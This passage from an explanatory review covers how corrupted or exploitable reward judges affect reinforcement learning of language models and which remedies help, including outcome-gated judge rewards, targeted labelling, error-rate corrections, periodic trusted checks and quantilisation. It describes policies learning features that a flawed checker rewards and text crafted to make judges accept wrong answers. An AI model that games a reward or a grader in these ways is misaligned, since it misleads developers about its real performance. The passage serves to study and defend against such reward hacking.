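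Everitt and colleagues showed that even agents that know only a limited number of states have corrupted rewards, and try to compensate, can still do almost as badly as possible. They had more success with richer data, which lets the agent learn about a state's value from sources other than that state's own reward. For example, if at most one source is wrong about an answer, three sources are enough to find the truth by majority, and five are enough if at most two are wrong.

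Denser feedback could help developers find errors as well as transmit them. But twenty rubric marks from one judge are not twenty independent sources, and even Kohli's nine judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones. An outcome check is a more useful second source because it fails for different reasons than the judge does. With a few hundred checked answers, a developer could calculate which criteria the judge tends to mark as met in answers that fail the check. With only an overall verdict from the judge, the developer could tell that something was wrong but not which criteria were involved.

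### Letting the outcome check switch the judge on and off

One simple design pays the judge's bonus only to answers that pass the outcome check. The earlier reward r = c + 0.2v, where c is 1 for a right answer and v is the judge's plausibility score, becomes

r = c × (1 + 0.2v)

A wrong answer now gets a reward of zero however plausible the judge finds it, so the judge's scores only rank the right answers. If two of eight answers are right and have plausibility scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their advantages are +1.81 and +1.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

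The rule protects correctness by removing the judge's help where the policy most needs it, since eight wrong answers in a group again receive the same reward. When all eight are right, the judge's scores alone still determine their ranking, as they did under the original reward.

*VeriGate* does the reverse and uses a step grader only when every attempt fails. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the method applies ordinary GRPO to the answer check. If all the answers are wrong, each step's credit is the sum of the grader's scores from that step onwards. The method then subtracts the average credit over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers are right, the reward produces no update.

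The experiments compared this with using the grader all the time, and also tried multiplying the step scores into one score for the whole solution. These are the average accuracies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| One grader score per solution, always | 10.0% |
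| One grader score per solution, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, always | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, only when every attempt fails | 27.8% |

Restricting the grader mattered much more than how its scores were combined. The method gained only 3.0 points over the answer check alone, and more than two-thirds of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which used no grader, averaged 26.6%. With a 7B policy, the method raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains. One of those gains, 50% on AIME, amounts to one more correct answer out of 30.

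The gate also opens often for a fallback. Before training, the 1.5B policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH prompts and on 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. The grader would control the update on all of these prompts. It is also least reliable on them, because its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH.

*VeriGate* proves that the advantages don't change if the grader raises or rescales all the credit in a group equally. That removes only biases that every attempt shares. A preference for one attempt's style over another's still affects the update, and so does the number of steps. For example, if two wrong solutions have two and four steps and the grader gives every step 0.5, the first step of the longer solution gets an advantage of +1.72 and the first step of the shorter one gets −0.16.

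### Choosing which answers to check

A developer who can get trusted answers to only a limited number of questions can choose the ones where a wrong reward would do the most harm. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a policy that otherwise graded itself. The policy's most common answer to each question served as the answer key, but the researchers could get the true answer for 20% of the questions.

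At first, majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when most of the majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. Later, training makes the majority's mistakes more common, and the rewards become less accurate. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training score kept rising.

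To measure the value of a true answer, Wang and colleagues calculate the group's advantages twice, once with the true answer and once with the majority's, and take the distance between the two lists:

gap = √(Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i under the true key, and Ãᵢ is its advantage under the majority answer. If the majority is right, the gap is zero. If all eight answers are wrong, the true key makes every advantage zero, and the gap is 2.8. If five answers share a mistake and two are right, the gap is 5.3. A label is therefore most useful on questions that the policy sometimes gets right but usually gets wrong in the same way, because there it both prevents a bad update and supplies a good one.

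Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, has to predict the gap before obtaining that answer. One small classifier estimates whether the majority is right, and another estimates the gap, using the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how much the answers agree. CARE keeps the majority's answer where it looks reliable, obtains the true answer where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the remaining questions. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models.

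| True answers used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| None, majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, with the largest actual gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying labels for randomly chosen questions was no better than buying none. But better targeting can't be the main reason for CARE's success, because CARE also beat the method that chose questions using the actual gaps. That method kept the majority's answers for the other 80% of questions, while CARE discarded the doubtful ones. When Wang and colleagues restricted the competing methods to their purchased labels, those methods improved too. A developer who can check a fifth of the questions may get better results by ignoring many of the others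 than by training on bad rewards for them.

The experiment used majority votes, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with a judge. But the gap would be easy to calculate for a judge's scores, and it would be large wherever the judge favours an answer that the check rejects.

A trusted check can also cover more questions if it examines one answer per question instead of eight. In work that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the policy earned a reward for the majority's answer only after Lean proved it. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 35.40%, compared with 35.56% when training used true answers. Lean was also an imperfect check here, because a program first had to translate each answer into a formal statement, and 84.5% of the answers that the whole procedure accepted were correct.

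### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Instead of deciding which rewards to trust, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust all of them. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace a pass-or-fail reward r with

r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The denominator is J. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, the reward for a pass becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The average rewards then match those of a perfect judge, which gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. A right answer passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

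Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any shift or change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

The researchers set aside 20% of GSM8K, about 1,500 problems, to measure the error rates of two reward models. Half of the answers were right, and the other half were right answers made wrong by changing their numbers. One reward model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the right ones, and the other accepted 2.0% and rejected 39.2%. In training with Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 2.3 points with either reward model, and Llama-3.2-1B's by 4.5 and 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward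 model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The smaller gains could be due to chance. The researchers also tested the correction in ordinary GRPO without changing the standard deviation. They argue that the correction has no effect on the advantages in this case, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model. They take the drop as evidence that the second adjustment is necessary, but if the advantages were the same, most of the drop must come from variation between runs.

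With Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. If the developer uses one pair of error rates for all questions, this is equivalent to giving the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Egashira and colleagues describe a similar correction by other researchers as effectively a change in learning rate. This might explain why, in El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, the corrected Llama policy reached 71.0%, while training with no errors reached only 65.7%. The original settings may have given the reward too little weight for that model.

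A larger update can make up for the weaker signal that random errors cause, but it can't change which answer in a group scores highest. If a judge always accepts answers that contain a certain phrase, a larger update makes the model learn to use that phrase faster.

The number of checked answers needed also rises steeply as the judge gets worse. To estimate J within a relative error of δ, with a failure probability of at most η, El Mansouri and colleagues' guarantee requires

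m ≥ 2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

right answers and the same number of wrong ones. For an error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, this is about 1,800 of each when J is 0.7 but 21,900 when J is 0.2. The checked answers should also resemble the policy's own. An answer with altered numbers may be easier or harder to catch than a mistake that the policy would make, and the policy's mistakes change during training.

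A developer can avoid that last problem by estimating the rates as training goes on. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second checker. When the main checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With naturally occurring errors, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

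Zhu and Kang found that this kind of correction fails when half of the training questions have answer keys copied from the model's own mistakes. Even with the true error rates, it did no better overall than ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other modified algorithms. All of them remained 3.1 to 7.3% behind training on correct keys. One pair of error rates can't fit both halves of such a dataset, because questions with correct keys need no correction, while those with wrong keys need a different answer to be rewarded. The model also reproduces its own old mistakes very easily. When every key was wrong in this way, the average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys.

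In Zhu and Kang's database task, one researcher proposed corrections to the answer keys and a second verified them. They changed 372 of the 600 keys (62%), and training on the corrected set avoided the 5–12% loss mentioned earlier. The algorithmic correction did not consistently improve results on the original set, and it made them significantly worse with the largest GPT-OSS model. The errors in this task were in reference answers, not in a judge's scores, but a judge that shares the policy's misconceptions would produce similar ones.

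### Returning to a trusted checker during training

Egashira and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require estimating the judge's errors. They used a corrupted checker for most training steps and a perfect one for the rest. In the arithmetic runs that had levelled off early, accuracy kept rising when every tenth step used the perfect checker, though the rise came later than in an error-free run. In the run that had collapsed, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step. At that rate, a 500-step run with 256 answers per step would need 64,000 trusted checks, compared with 12,800 at one step in ten.

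In most cases the policy still learned the feature that the corrupted checker rewarded, but it also learned to do the arithmetic correctly, and its answers contained both. The corrupted checker then accepted nearly every answer, so the answers in each of its groups tied, and almost all further learning came from the perfect checker. The method prevented the worst damage largely by making the corrupted feedback irrelevant. A developer would still have to remove the feature from the finished model.

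This limits what we can expect from mixtures like PURE's, whose occasional answer checks didn't always prevent collapse either. The share of trusted feedback a run needs depends on how strongly the judge's error competes with the skill, and the developer usually doesn't know that in advance.

Trusted checks can also improve the judge. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which researchers found short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. During GRPO training, average false positives over ten runs fell from 655 to 42, and the new judge prevented all eight collapses seen with the old one across two datasets. But a fresh search found other text that the improved judges accepted 8.75 to 31% of the time. The developer would have to repeat the search as the policy changes.

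### Remedies that researchers have tested only offline

Many proposed defences have been tested only on fixed answers, where no policy can adapt to the defence. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Neither of the corrections based on error rates has been tested against such false positives.

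One method trains a judge on answers that are cut off after their opening words and labelled as wrong. In offline tests, this reduced the judge's acceptance of empty openings to 0.1%, but the method is untested as a training reward. Methods that combine judges and account for their shared errors are also untested as training rewards. Tighter graders for software agents cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task performance, but most work of this kind evaluates models after training.

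### When no answer can be checked

For a short story or personal advice, a developer can't estimate error rates, get a true answer or wait for an outcome check to fail. Some parts of an open-ended answer may still be checkable. A program can count the words in a story or confirm that a cited article exists, so training the policy shouldn't rely on a judge for these checks. Fixing the rubric before training can remove some of the remaining errors.

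Expert ratings can serve as a second, scarce source of feedback. Experts also make systematic errors, and they may share some with the judge, such as favoring confident prose. Their ratings are therefore most informative where they disagree with the judge. Someone still has to assume which source to trust, and more data from the judge can't settle that.

Everitt and colleagues also propose quantilisation, a partial defence that doesn't require finding the errors. The agent picks at random from the options that score well instead of always choosing the one with the highest reward. Suppose 20 of a policy's answers score above a threshold, and only the highest-scoring one exploits a flaw in the judge. Taking the highest-scoring answer selects the exploit every time, while a random choice among the 20 selects it 5% of the time. This works only while good answers greatly outnumber exploits, so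 it suits choosing among a fixed policy's answers better than a long training run that makes the exploit more common.
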